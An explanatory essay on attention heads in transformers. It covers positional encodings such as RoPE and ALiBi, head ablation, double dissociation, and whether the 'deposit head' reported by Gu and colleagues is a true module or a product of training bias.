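# Specialised attention heads: genuine modules or a by-product of training?

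## Attention heads, positional signals and the question

Nearly all large language models are transformers, neural networks that process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). A transformer updates its representation of each token by mixing in information from the others, and attention heads do this mixing. Each layer has several heads running in parallel, and a large model has hundreds or thousands in all.

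Researchers can test what an attention head contributes by switching it off and measuring what the model then gets wrong. Often the damage is slight, but sometimes one head carries almost an entire function. The network may then contain a part for that function, as a car contains a part for steering. Or training may have happened to concentrate the computation in a head that has few of the other properties people expect of a part.

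### Inside a head

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the transformer and the form of attention that language models still build on. Each token enters a layer as a vector, a list of numbers. An attention head multiplies that vector by three matrices learned in training to produce three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value.

To find out how much token i should draw on token j, the head takes the dot product of i's query and j's key, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The dot product is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way. Dividing by the square root of the key's length, dₖ, gives the attention logit:

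logit(i, j) = qᵢ·kⱼ / √dₖ

The division stops the logits from growing with the size of the head. A function called softmax then turns the logits into weights. It raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the weights are positive and sum to one:

weight(i, j) = exp(logit(i, j)) / Σₘ exp(logit(i, m))

Logits of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become weights of about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The head's result for token i is the weighted sum of the value vectors. A fourth matrix maps this sum back to the full vector length so that the layer can add it to the token's representation. Queries and keys therefore determine how much information comes from each token, and values determine what that information is. In models that generate text, a causal mask sets the logit of every later token to minus infinity, so that a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens.

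A single attention head gives each token one set of weights, and so one average. A verb may need information from both its subject and the word just before it, and a single average blurs the two. Vaswani and colleagues gave this as their reason for using several heads. Their base model had eight heads per layer, each working with vectors of 64 numbers instead of the full 512, so the eight together required about as much computation as one full-size head.

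The heads of a layer combine by addition. In *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023) write the attention output at each position as a sum with one term per head. This is mathematically equivalent to the original method of joining the heads' outputs end to end and multiplying by one large matrix. An experimenter can therefore delete one head's term and leave the others in that layer unchanged.

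### Why attention needs a positional signal

The positions i and j appear in the logit only as labels, so its value doesn't depend on where the tokens stand. Li (2026), in *Position Encoding in Transformers*, writes this as Attn(PX) = P Attn(X), which means that reordering the input tokens X by any permutation P reorders the output vectors in the same way. Without a mask or some other source of order, the word "dog" would have the same representation in "dog bites man" and "man bites dog".

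Designers have found several ways to supply what is missing. In the formulas that follow, the factor √dₖ is left out for readability.

Absolute encoding adds a position vector to each token's vector before the first layer, xᵢ = eᵢ + pᵢ, where eᵢ stands for the word and pᵢ for the place. Vaswani and colleagues filled pᵢ with sines and cosines of different wavelengths: entries 2r and 2r+1 are sin(i/10000^(2r/D)) and cos(i/10000^(2r/D)), with D the length of the vector. They also tried position vectors learned in training and got nearly identical results, although a learned table has no entry for positions beyond its maximum length. If M stands for the product of the query and key matrices, the first-layer logit multiplies out into four terms:

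(eᵢ + pᵢ)ᵀM(eⱼ + pⱼ) = eᵢᵀMeⱼ + eᵢᵀMpⱼ + pᵢᵀMeⱼ + pᵢᵀMpⱼ

The outer terms compare word with word and place with place. The two in the middle mix them.

The T5 bias adds a number to the logit, giving qᵢ·kⱼ + b(i − j), and leaves the token vectors unchanged. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) introduced it with their model T5 in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*. Each head has its own 32 learned values of b. The steps are fine for nearby tokens and coarser further out, and all distances beyond 128 share one value.

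ALiBi, short for "attention with linear biases", replaces the learned number with a fixed penalty, so the logit becomes qᵢ·kⱼ − m(i − j). Press, Smith and Lewis chose the slope m before training in *Train Short, Test Long* (2021) and gave each head a different one, from 1/2 down to 1/256 in a layer of eight heads. At a distance of eight tokens, the head with the steepest slope subtracts 4 from the logit and the head with the shallowest subtracts about 0.03. Heads in an ALiBi model therefore differ in range before training starts, so this part of their specialisation comes from the design.

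In NoPE, short for "no positional encoding", the attention score is qᵢ·kⱼ with no positional term. Without a positional signal, an encoder such as BERT, where every token can attend to every other, treats its input as a bag of words. A model with a causal mask does not, because the first token can attend to one token, the second to two, and so on. Kazemnejad and colleagues proved that a single head can use this difference to encode position. If all keys are equal, the attention weights are uniform. If the value is also 1 for the marker that opens the sequence and 0 for every other token, the head's output at the t-th position is 1/t, from which the rest of the layer can recover t. This recovery step relies on a theorem about what sufficiently large networks can approximate, which Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) consider a practical limitation in *Round and Round We Go! What Makes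 Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?*

Still, NoPE models work. Wang, Ji and colleagues (*Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding*, 2024) found that a 1.1-billion-parameter NoPE model modelled language about as well as a rotary counterpart within the training length. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that, across ten reasoning and algorithmic tasks, NoPE ranked best on average at handling sequences longer than those in training.

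### The rotary identity

Rotary position encoding (RoPE) is the positional scheme that matters most to the question of specialised heads. Su, Lu and colleagues (2021) proposed it in *RoFormer*, and Chen, Yue and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding* as a core component of modern transformers for language, vision and 3D data. RoPE rotates the query and the key by an angle proportional to their positions before the dot product, and adds nothing to the token or the logit.

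Suppose that queries and keys have only two entries, so that each is an arrow in a plane. Let R(φ) be the matrix that turns an arrow by the angle φ:

R(φ) = [cos φ, −sin φ; sin φ, cos φ]

RoPE turns the query at position i by iθ and the key at position j by jθ, for some fixed angle θ. The logit becomes

(R(iθ)q)·(R(jθ)k) = qᵀR(iθ)ᵀR(jθ)k = qᵀR(−iθ)R(jθ)k = qᵀR((j − i)θ)k

The middle step holds because the transpose of a rotation is the reverse rotation, and the last holds because successive rotations add their angles. The positions therefore affect the result only through their difference, j − i. If both tokens move a hundred places along, both arrows turn by the same extra amount, so the angle between them doesn't change.

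The distance back from query to key is d = i − j, and φ is now the angle from the unrotated query to the unrotated key. The logit is then |q||k| cos(φ − dθ). If the two vectors are aligned before rotation, φ is zero and the logit is s·cos(dθ), where s is the unrotated content match q·k.

A real head has many such planes, one for each pair of entries in its queries and keys. It rotates pair r at the speed θᵣ = 10000^(−2r/dₖ), with r counting from zero, and adds up the pairs' dot products. The fastest pair turns by one radian (57 degrees) per token, and the slowest by roughly a ten-thousandth of that. Over a thousand tokens the slowest pair turns by about a tenth of a radian, and the cosine of that angle is still close to 1, so a rotary head can still match content almost regardless of distance.

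Su and colleagues argued that the sum tends to shrink as tokens move apart. But Li points out that each cosine oscillates, and Barbero and colleagues proved that for any query and any distance, some key makes the weight peak at exactly that distance. In a single plane, a key for which φ equals dθ does this.

### Adding and multiplying, with numbers

Su and colleagues called their method multiplicative, in contrast to the additive methods before it. *Deconstructing Positional Information* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) expands that contrast into a general classification, in which absolute encoding, the T5 bias and ALiBi are additive and RoPE is multiplicative. A small example illustrates the difference and shows where the labels mislead.

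This example compares a token with a strong content match, s = 4, and one with a weak match, s = 1, each at distance 2 and then at distance 4. The additive score uses b(d) = −d/2, the steepest ALiBi slope. The multiplicative score uses θ = 30 degrees, so cos(dθ) is 0.5 at distance 2 and −0.5 at distance 4. The columns headed "exp" give the weight before softmax divides by the total.

| Match s | Distance d | s + b(d) | exp | s·cos(dθ) | exp |
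|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 20.1 | 2 | 7.39 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | −2 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 1.65 |
| 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.37 | −0.5 | 0.61 |

Under the additive score, moving a token from distance 2 to distance 4 lowers its logit by one, whatever its content. Under the multiplicative score, the same move lowers the strong match's logit by four and the weak match's by one. It would not change the logit of a token with s = 0, and it would raise the logit of a token with negative s. If the strong match is at distance 4 and the weak match is at distance 2, the additive head gives the strong match 88 per cent of the weight, while the multiplicative head gives it 8 per cent.

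A positional bias such as T5's is a separate term from the content score in the logit, but the two multiply in the attention weight. Softmax takes exponentials, and exp(s + b) = exp(s)exp(b), so whatever a head adds to a logit becomes a factor in the weight. Suppose a strong content match scores 4 and a weak one scores 1, and training sets the bias to 3 at distance 4 and to 0 everywhere else. A strong match at distance 4 then has a logit of 7, while a strong match at any other distance and a weak match at distance 4 each have a logit of 4. The token that meets both conditions gets e³, or about twenty, times the weight of a token that meets only one. A single head with an additive bias can therefore find "the matching word four places back".

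This head cannot apply different distance preferences to different words, because the factor exp(b) is the same for all of them. A rotary head can, since the distance at which its logit peaks depends on the query and the key. Absolute encoding falls somewhere in between because of the two mixed terms in its logit. Any explanation of why rotary models concentrate a function in one head therefore has to rest on how far a head's distance preference can vary with the words, rather than on whether the head combines content and position at all.

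### Removing a head, and what it leaves open

Head ablation is the standard way to find out whether a model depends on a head. The experimenter runs the trained model on a test set, runs it again with one head's output removed, and compares the scores. Gu and colleagues set the output to zero, one head at a time, which takes 96 measurements in a model of six layers with sixteen heads each. Other researchers substitute the head's average output over many inputs. Because the later layers were trained with the head in place, zeroing its output can give them an input unlike any in training, and some of the drop in score may come from that unfamiliar input rather than from the missing information. Substituting the average keeps the head's usual contribution and removes only what varies from one input to the next. With either method, a large drop shows that this network, as it stands, depends on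 the head for this task. Comparing the drops across heads shows whether the function is concentrated in one head or spread over many.

If removing one attention head destroys a skill, the head may be a module, or training may merely have placed the skill there. Gu and colleagues found that a single early head, their "deposit head", carried nearly all the distance reasoning in small rotary models, and they attributed this to "a training bias rather than clean modularity". The ablation alone could not distinguish the two explanations, since both predict a large drop. Both can also be true, because training put every head where it is, including the useful and reusable ones. Whether the head is a module depends on whether it does an identifiable job largely on its own and whether the network can use that job in other tasks.

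The answer matters in practice to people who work on trained models. Calling a head "the distance head" implies a prediction about how it will behave on untested inputs, and that prediction may fail if the head has only fitted the training distribution. Someone who deletes a head to remove an unwanted ability needs to know whether other heads can take over its function and what else it was doing. A safety team might build a detector that reads one head's activity and raises an alarm when a certain computation takes place. If the location of that computation is an accident of one training run, the team may have to rebuild the detector for the next version of the model. Even in the same model, the head could stop performing that computation after further training.

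## What would make a specialised head a module

Whether a specialised head is a module depends partly on what "module" means. Engineers, psychologists and machine-learning researchers have used the word differently, and a head can meet one definition but not another.

Herbert Simon gave one of the loosest definitions in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He called a system nearly decomposable if interactions are strong within its parts and weak between them. In a house, heat evens out quickly within a room and slowly between rooms, so for a few minutes one can predict the kitchen's temperature while ignoring the bedrooms. *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, by Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues, applies the same idea to living things but also requires each part to have a distinct function. The attention heads in a layer have separate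 wiring before training starts, because each has its own query, key and value matrices, but it is in doubt whether each has a distinct function.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked for much more in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). A module in his sense handles one kind of input, runs automatically and breaks down in characteristic ways. Above all, it cannot draw on information held elsewhere in the mind, a property he called encapsulation. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has just measured them. Few attention heads could meet this standard. A head in the first layer receives only the token vectors and the positional signal, but a head in any later layer also receives whatever the earlier layers have added.

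### Learned masks and the network that learned addition twice

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) define a neural network module as a set of weights that performs a particular function. They look for two properties: specialisation, where the network uses different weights for very different functions, and reuse, where it applies the same weights wherever it needs the same function.

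To find a module, they freeze a trained network, choose a target function such as addition, and give each weight wᵢ a switch bᵢ, which is 1 to keep the weight and 0 to remove it. Behind each switch is a learned number lᵢ, and the switch is on with probability 1/(1 + exp(−lᵢ)). Training changes only these numbers, so as to minimise

task loss(b₁w₁, b₂w₂, …) + α Σᵢ lᵢ

The second term pushes all the switches towards zero, with a strength set by α, so a weight tends to survive only if the target function needs it. The switches can't rescale a weight, which limits how far the mask can alter the original computation. Still, choosing among a large number of weights is itself a kind of training. A successful mask proves that the network contains weights sufficient for the function, but not that the whole network normally relies on them. Csordás and colleagues therefore have a useful second check,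 the inverted mask, which deletes the module and keeps everything else.

Their most telling experiment used networks that had to add two pairs of numbers, a + b and c + d, modulo 100. Each pair had its own inputs and outputs. A single adder could have handled both, and the experimenters presented the pairs to the feed-forward network one at a time to make sharing possible. The network still learned addition separately for each pair. With the mask for the first pair applied, accuracy was 100 per cent on that pair and 1 per cent, which is chance, on the second. With the mask inverted, accuracy fell to 20 per cent on the first pair but held at 94 per cent on the second.

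When the experimenters instead gave a network addition and multiplication through the same inputs and outputs, it specialised somewhat, sharing fewer weights in the hidden layers than in the input and output layers. Sharing depended more on whether the operations used the same inputs and outputs than on whether they were similar. Csordás and colleagues suggest that reuse is hard to learn because ordinary weights have to transform data and route it at the same time. Attention partly separates these functions, since queries and keys determine where information comes from and values carry the content. The networks in the addition experiments had no attention, so the failure to reuse may be milder in transformers.

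Csordás and colleagues did include a transformer in a test of recombination using SCAN, a task in which a model translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The networks first learned the full range of commands. The researchers then trained masks on a restricted set in which "jump" appeared only by itself, although other verbs appeared in combinations. If the networks had a general rule for "twice", the weights needed for the restricted set should also have handled "jump twice". Accuracy on the missing combinations fell sharply in both the transformer and a recurrent network. In the recurrent network, the mask had removed almost half of the output weights for "jump". Those weights had served particular combinations, even though the same rules governed all of them.

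### Six tests

The table lists experiments that test whether a head fits the working definition of a module, which is a part that does an identifiable job largely alone and that the network can reuse or recombine. The last column describes a head in which training has accumulated computation without producing a reusable part.

| Test | Experiment | A module | A mere pile-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective damage | Remove the head and score several tasks | Scores fall on tasks that need the job and hold elsewhere | Scores fall on the training task; other losses match no single job |
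| Sufficiency | Keep the head and replace the outputs of the other heads with averages | Most of the job survives | The job fails without many small contributions |
| Reuse | Remove the head during a different task that needs the same job | The same head matters | Other heads do the job there |
| Recombination | Pair the job with others in ways absent from training | The head still works | The head fails outside familiar combinations |
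| Recurrence across seeds | Retrain from new random starting points | A head with the same role may or may not return | The same, depending on how strong the training bias is |
| Costless disappearance | Retrain with another encoding or optimiser | The pattern may go or stay | The pattern goes and scores hold up |

The effects of removing a head are easy to misread. Suppose a head measures distance, and the model uses that distance both to copy the word four places back and to judge which of two names came last. Removing the head should hurt both tasks. This is evidence of reuse, but an experimenter who expected a module to affect exactly one task would count it as evidence against a module. A small drop in performance is also ambiguous, because a backup head may have taken over.

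Retraining a model or changing its encoding can help show why a head specialises. If a role returns in every run, something in the data, architecture or optimiser favours it, but the role could be reusable or useless. Heads have to be matched across runs by function rather than number, because the heads in a layer are interchangeable at the start. If the role is no longer concentrated in particular heads under another encoding, and the model performs just as well, then the task never required that concentration. That doesn't settle what the head was doing in the original model, where it could still have been a working part.

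### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists have argued about selective damage for much longer than AI researchers have. They infer the structure of the mind from what patients lose after brain injury, and their strongest evidence has traditionally been the double dissociation, in which two patients show opposite patterns of loss. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, gives a classic example from reading. One patient, KT, could read all regular and invented words but only 47 per cent of irregular words. Another, WB, could read 90 per cent of real words but not even the simplest invented ones. Many researchers concluded that the brain has one route for applying spelling rules and another for looking up whole words.

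The same logic applies to two heads and two tasks. These accuracies are invented:

| Model | Distance task | Copying task |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 95% | 95% |
| Head A removed | 40% | 93% |
| Head B removed | 94% | 45% |

Taken alone, the row for head A is a single dissociation. It might mean that head A handles distance, or that the distance task is more fragile, so that almost any damage to the model would hurt it first. The row for head B makes the second explanation unlikely, because there the model can still do the distance task but fails at copying. The two tasks therefore probably depend on different parts of the model.

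Some results look similar but support much less. Suppose a model scored 80 per cent on distance and 60 per cent on copying with head A removed, but 20 per cent on distance and 40 per cent on copying with head B removed. Distance is ahead of copying after the first removal and behind it after the second, but removing head B is worse for both tasks. A single shared resource could explain this pattern if distance held up better under mild damage and copying under severe damage. Bullinaria calls this a resource artefact. To rule it out, the model has to do better on distance with head B removed than with head A removed, and the reverse on copying, as in the table.

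Even a proper double dissociation can mislead about what the parts do, because separable sets of weights can do the same job. Csordás and colleagues found one between two sets of weights that both did addition, each for a different pair of numbers. Deleting the weights for the first pair left accuracy at 20 per cent on that pair and 94 per cent on the other. Deleting the weights for the second pair left accuracy at 92 per cent on the first and 21 per cent on the second.

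David Plaut pushed the objection further in *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995). His network read words by way of their meaning and had no separable component for any type of word. As *Commentary on Thomas* explains, one set of connections led forward from spelling to meaning, and a recurrent set let the units for meaning influence one another. Concrete words such as "chair" had more features of meaning than abstract words, so they made better use of the recurrent connections and depended less on the forward ones. Damage to the forward connections therefore impaired the reading of abstract words more, and damage to the recurrent connections impaired the reading of concrete words more. Both kinds of word used both sets of connections, to different degrees, though by the usual reasoning these results would show a separate module for each kind. Different random lesions to the same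 set of connections could also produce either deficit.

Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, make a statistical version of the point. They damaged a network with a single route and a single mechanism. Most lesions had similar effects on both tasks, but a few in the tails of an ordinary bell curve happened to fall on opposite sides, producing apparent double dissociations. The same can happen with attention heads. A model with 96 heads has 4,560 pairs, and a researcher who searches them all for the most contrasting pair will probably find an impressive one. Confirming the pair on fresh data deals with noise in the scores, but not with chance differences between heads that perform the same mixture of jobs, so the researcher also has to report how the damage is spread over all 96.

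Bullinaria defends much of the older inference. He argues that fully distributed networks produce only single dissociations once one excludes resource artefacts, confusions between how regular and how frequent words are, and the quirks of very small models, in which one neuron can act as a module by itself. In his view, Plaut uses the terms differently but reaches the same conclusion. The dispute is then about whether two pathways with an unequal division of labour should be called "modules". The damage correctly revealed that Plaut's pathways differed, but it could not supply the right label for them. "Abstract-word pathway" describes the experimenter's choice of test words better than it describes the computation, and "distance head" may be the same sort of label. Nick Chater, a cognitive scientist who worked with Bullinaria on these questions, concluded that double dissociation cannot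 in general uncover cognitive structure, and that researchers must weigh each case alongside other evidence. For heads, that evidence has to come largely from reuse and recombination.

### How a structure arose and what it is

A head that arose from training bias can still be a module, because its origin doesn't determine what it is now. Gu and colleagues contrasted training bias with modularity when they described their deposit head, but experiments on simulated evolution show how a training pressure can produce real modules.

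Living things are modular, but simulated evolution had usually produced non-modular networks. In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*, Kashtan and Alon (2005) changed the goal over time so that each new goal combined the same subproblems differently, and modular networks evolved. The changing goals seem to have moved the population to a region of possible networks where good solutions to the different goals were only a few mutations apart.

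Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, evolved modular networks while keeping the goal fixed. The networks had at most 23 nodes and classified eight-pixel images by whether the left and right halves both contained an object. In one condition, selection rewarded accuracy alone. In the other, it also favoured shorter connections, though only a quarter of the time. The researchers measured modularity with a standard score, Q, which compares the number of connections inside modules with the number expected in a random network. After 25,000 generations, the median Q was 0.42 when selection favoured shorter connections and 0.18 when it rewarded accuracy alone. The left and right inputs ended up in separate modules in 56 per cent of the runs that favoured shorter connections and in none of the others.

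The task then changed so that the networks had to report whether either half contained an object, which combined the same subproblems in a new way. Networks that had evolved with a connection cost, and were still subject to it, needed a median of 3 generations to reach perfect accuracy, while the others needed 65. This is close to the recombination test in the table, although the networks had a little time to adapt.

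The original task didn't require modules. When Clune and colleagues searched for the best network at each combination of cost and modularity, they found many non-modular networks with perfect accuracy. The connection cost acted as a training bias, steering evolution towards one of several kinds of solution that worked equally well. Clune and colleagues considered calling their modules spandrels, the biological term for traits that arise as a side effect of selection for something else. Even if they arose as a side effect, the modules made later adaptation faster. In a follow-up, *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (2015), Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues found that the same cost also arranged modules into hierarchies, and that hierarchy helped networks adapt even after controlling for modularity.

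These were tiny networks that evolved by mutation and selection, whereas large transformers learn by gradient descent. The results are also a reason to be cautious about inferring function from wiring. The connection cost raised Q, though by less, even on a problem that needed all eight pixels at once and so had no separate parts to solve.

Training pressures can localise computation in language models too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, describes a method called gradient routing, which limits which weights can learn from chosen material. The corresponding computation then forms in a region picked in advance, which engineers can later switch off. The survey also describes an experiment in which a model trained on one task before another learned the two in separable circuits, which made later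 training to refuse requests more precise. In both cases researchers know exactly which training pressure produced the structure, and the structure is useful because it is separable.

Evidence that rotary encoding pushes distance reasoning into one head would establish a training bias, but the head could still be a module. Showing that it isn't one requires evidence that it cannot be reused or recombined, or that it needs a great deal of help to do its job.

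### Three indicators from training and scale

Barez and colleagues also offer a quicker way to recognise modules, by looking for three signs together: abrupt transitions during training, trends that emerge as models get larger, and solutions that fall into distinct clusters across seeds. A structure with all three is, in their words, "a strong candidate for a discrete, functionally specialised mechanism". This approach is appealing because researchers can look for the signs before they know what a head does.

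Abrupt transitions are weak evidence by themselves, as the survey notes. A sudden jump can come from many diffuse parts. In one set of controlled experiments, many heads gradually learned to continue repeated patterns, and their combined contributions made the model's overall performance jump even though no single head had changed suddenly. An identifiable mechanism can also form without a jump of its own. In small networks that learn modular arithmetic, the circuit that solves the problem in general grows slowly while the test score stays flat, and the score jumps only when that circuit outweighs memorised answers.

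The survey cites a 2024 workshop paper for the indicators as a set. The longer version, *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025), is about performance. Zhao and colleagues trained small rotary transformers to add numbers, with 200 seeds at each model size, and tested them on numbers longer than any in training. At many sizes the scores split into a high cluster and a low one. As models grew, the proportion of successful runs mostly rose gradually, but the most common score jumped from low to high. A researcher who trained one model per size could therefore see a sudden breakthrough when a run happened to land in the high cluster.

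This weakens the case for three separate signs. If clustering across seeds produces the apparent jump with scale, the two are roughly one piece of evidence. Clusters of scores also differ from clusters of solutions, since two networks can both score 100 per cent yet work quite differently internally.

Clustering can also disappear for reasons unrelated to modularity. Zhao and colleagues took language models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, reset their final layers, and trained each from 20 seeds on data that was one-tenth multiple-choice questions. The smaller model's runs split into two groups, largely according to whether they had learned the answer format. All the larger model's runs beat random guessing. By the clustering criterion, the larger model lost a sign of modular structure just by learning the task reliably. A head that took on the same role in every run would also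 fail the criterion, although most researchers would find it more interesting than a head that appeared in half the runs.

The indicators can still help a researcher decide which heads to examine and at which stage of training. But none of them involves giving the model a second task, so a structure could show all three and still be single-purpose, like each of the duplicate adders.

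## The experiment in which one rotary head carries relative distance

Gu and colleagues found the deposit head while comparing positional encodings. A first version of their study appeared in 2025, and they presented the final one in 2026 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They trained small transformers to report the distance between two words, removed the heads one by one, and then changed the encoding to see whether the pattern would move or disappear. They concluded that the head is the product of a training bias and not a module, but their experiments support the first claim much better than the second.

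### Content and position in the logit

The study starts from a way of writing down all of a head's logits at once. Imagine a grid with the logit of query i and key j in row i and column j. For the additive encodings, the grid is a sum:

L = G_qk + G_qp + G_pk + G_p + B

The four G terms are grids of dot products that compare word with word, word with place, place with word, and place with place. Absolute encoding produces all four. B is the bias used in T5 or ALiBi. It depends only on the distance i − j, so it is constant along each diagonal, which makes it a Toeplitz matrix. Any term that an encoding doesn't use is zero.

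For RoPE, the grid is a product:

L = (G_qk + G_qp + G_pk + G_p) ∘ G_e

The symbol ∘ means multiplication entry by entry. G_e holds a rotation for each entry, and the angle again depends only on i − j. RoPE adds no position vectors, but the place terms stay in the formula because tokens in deeper layers can carry positional information added by earlier layers.

This formula simplifies what a rotary head does, because Gu and colleagues replace its several rotation speeds with one representative rotation for each distance. For example, a head might have two pairs of entries whose cosines at some distance are 0 and 1. If a query and key match by 3 in the first pair and by 1 in the second, their logit is 1. If they match by 1 in the first pair and by 3 in the second, it is 3. The total match is 4 in both cases and the distance is the same, so no single rotation for that distance can produce both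 logits, and the product is exact only within each pair. The speeds a head mainly uses therefore depend on which pairs contain its content match, and part of the case against modularity concerns this dependence.

### Two tasks and six encodings

In the distance task, the model has to report how far apart two trigger words are, which requires combining what the words are with where they stand. In the counting task, it has to report how many trigger words the sequence contains, wherever they are. Gu and colleagues intended this task to require no positional information.

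The networks had six layers with 16 heads each, token vectors of 256 numbers, a vocabulary of 574 and sequences of at most 128 tokens. Training ran for 100 passes through the data on the distance task and 150 on the counting task, with 30 per cent of the examples held back for testing. The first version of the study used a single seed, and the final version lists five.

The researchers compared RoPE, absolute encoding, a T5-style learned relative bias, ALiBi, NoPE and an encoding they call "random", whose positional term is randomly initialised and not tied to distance. The table gives test accuracy where the researchers reported it and otherwise describes the learning curves.

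| Encoding | Distance task | Counting task | Removing single heads (distance task) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 92.64%; learns fastest | 69.43% | One early head dominates |
| Absolute | Second to RoPE | Mild harm | Some early heads matter, others don't |
| Random | Fits the training data, does worse on the test | Largest gap between training and test | – |
| T5-style bias | Doesn't generalise | Similar to NoPE | Scattered |
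| ALiBi | Poor | Suffers most | Scattered |
| NoPE | 3.51% | 77.69% | No dominant head |

The distance results roughly matched the researchers' predictions, but the counting results are harder to interpret. Gu and colleagues describe RoPE's test accuracy on counting as superior, yet by their own figures it is eight points below NoPE's. A hybrid model they tried later reached 97.41 per cent, well above NoPE.

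Counting may need positional information. An attention head takes an average, so its output is the same for three trigger words among 60 tokens as for six among 120, since both are 5 per cent. If the sequences vary in length, recovering the count also requires the length.

NoPE's failure on the distance task fits a proof by Barbero and colleagues that a NoPE head can't learn a pattern in which every token attends to itself or to the token just before it, whereas a rotary head can. The failure of the two additive biases is more surprising. Gu and colleagues attribute it to the lack of a mechanism for coupling content with position, but an additive bias does couple the two once softmax takes exponentials. An ALiBi head at the second trigger word could pick out the first by its content and give it a weight that shrinks with distance. A later part of the network could then work out the distance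 from that weight. The low scores therefore probably reflect what these networks learned in 100 passes through the data rather than a limit of the encodings.

### Removing the heads one at a time

Gu and colleagues then zeroed the output of each of the rotary model's 96 heads in turn and measured accuracy on the distance task. Removing one head in the first layer caused what they call a "catastrophic accuracy drop". Removing any one of the other 95 made little difference. An eight-layer model also had one critical head in the first layer, and removing any other head barely changed its accuracy.

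All the models were trained with dropout, which switches off a random tenth of the values it is applied to at each training step and so discourages a network from relying on any one of them. The deposit head still formed, but ordinary dropout hardly ever removes a whole head at once, so it puts little pressure on the network to develop a backup head.

The unfamiliar input that zeroing creates for later layers can't explain the result, because zeroing any of the other 15 heads in the first layer also creates unfamiliar input, and that didn't cause trouble. The researchers call the pattern stable, which is reasonable given that they tested five seeds and two depths. However, their head-by-head plots don't separate the seeds, so it is hard to judge how much the damage varies between runs.

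The researchers also removed heads from a rotary model trained to count, found no positional effect, and confined their later experiments to the distance task. Because the distance and counting results come from different networks, they do not establish selective damage, in which removing a head impairs distance but not counting. Testing for that requires one network that has learned both tasks.

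The other 95 heads are probably not all idle, either. Gu and colleagues describe them as "effectively position-agnostic for this task", but removing one head would also produce a flat result if another head did the same job. Some of the work in these models is probably duplicated in this way. For example, if the model gives its answer at the end of the sequence, a later head has to carry the distance there from the trigger word, where the first layer computed it. No single later head is indispensable, so more than one must be able to do this.

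Removing heads one at a time shows that the network depends on the deposit head, but not how much the deposit head depends on other heads. The sufficiency test, which keeps the deposit head and averages out the other 15 heads in its layer, would address this directly.

### The wrong comparison and the right one

Gu and colleagues contrast the deposit head with the flat results for NoPE, ALiBi and the T5-style bias, which they attribute to scattered positional information. This contrast is much weaker than it looks. The NoPE model got only 3.51 per cent of the distances right with all its heads in place, so removing heads could not lower its accuracy by more than 3.51 points. A model that hasn't learned to measure distance has no such function to concentrate in one head or spread across several. The same objection applies to the two models with additive biases, which also did poorly.

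Absolute encoding is the fair comparison for RoPE because it came second on the task. Only some of its early heads mattered when ablated. The two encodings that did best on the distance task therefore differ in degree, since both depend on particular early heads but RoPE depends on fewer. To measure this difference, researchers could make the task easy enough for every encoding to master, then compare how much the effect of ablation varies from head to head.

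Even the remaining difference may arise simply because one rotary head is enough to carry relative distance. Each head in these models works with 16 numbers, grouped into eight pairs. At the usual speeds, the pairs turn by 1, 0.32, 0.1, 0.03, 0.01, 0.003, 0.001 and 0.0003 radians per token. The fifth pair turns by 1.27 radians over the longest possible distance, 127 tokens. That is less than half a turn, so its cosine falls steadily as the distance grows and has a different value at each distance.

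Suppose that a head at the second trigger word matches the first with a score of 4 in this pair, and that 100 other tokens have logits of 0. At distance d, the first trigger word gets the weight

exp(4 cos(0.01d)) / (exp(4 cos(0.01d)) + 100)

The attention weight is 35 per cent at a distance of 10, 25 per cent at 50 and 8 per cent at 100. The feed-forward network that follows attention in each layer could learn to translate this weight into a distance. Distances of 10 and 11 would give almost the same weight, so the head would need its faster-rotating pairs, which it also has, to tell them apart.

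*CRoPE* (2026), which proposes a more economical form of RoPE, makes a related point with a toy task. The token "next" has to attend to the token one place ahead, and the token "nexnext" to the one two places ahead. A rotary head can do this in one layer because its preferred distance can vary with the word. *CRoPE* argues that one layer with absolute encoding can't, because the balance between word and position is already fixed in the input. If the same holds for measuring distance, a model with absolute encoding needs several heads to do what a rotary model does with one. The damage would then be more spread out simply because more heads share the job.

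This would explain why the job can be concentrated in one head, but not why the other first-layer heads, which start with the same abilities, don't learn it as well.

One way to separate the two issues is to remove the competition between heads. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026) uses a 12-layer rotary transformer with one head per layer, so no two heads in a layer can divide or duplicate a job. It also scores each head by how its attention weights change when the input tokens change places. The head is positional if the weights stay where they were and symbolic if they move with the tokens.

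A deposit head that worked as in the calculation above would be neither, because it would have to attend to the trigger words wherever they appeared and also weight them by distance. Applying these scores to Gu and colleagues' models would help establish what the head does, which the size of the drop in accuracy can't show.

### Moving the head and dissolving it

To spread the function over more heads, Gu and colleagues first added absolute position vectors to the input of a rotary model. No first-layer head was critical any longer, but the pattern returned from the second layer onwards. They take this as a sign that concentration comes with rotary coupling itself and that extra positional information at the input can't remove it. The result also means that a small change to the input can relocate the function, so anyone monitoring or editing "the distance head" would have to find it again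 in each new model.

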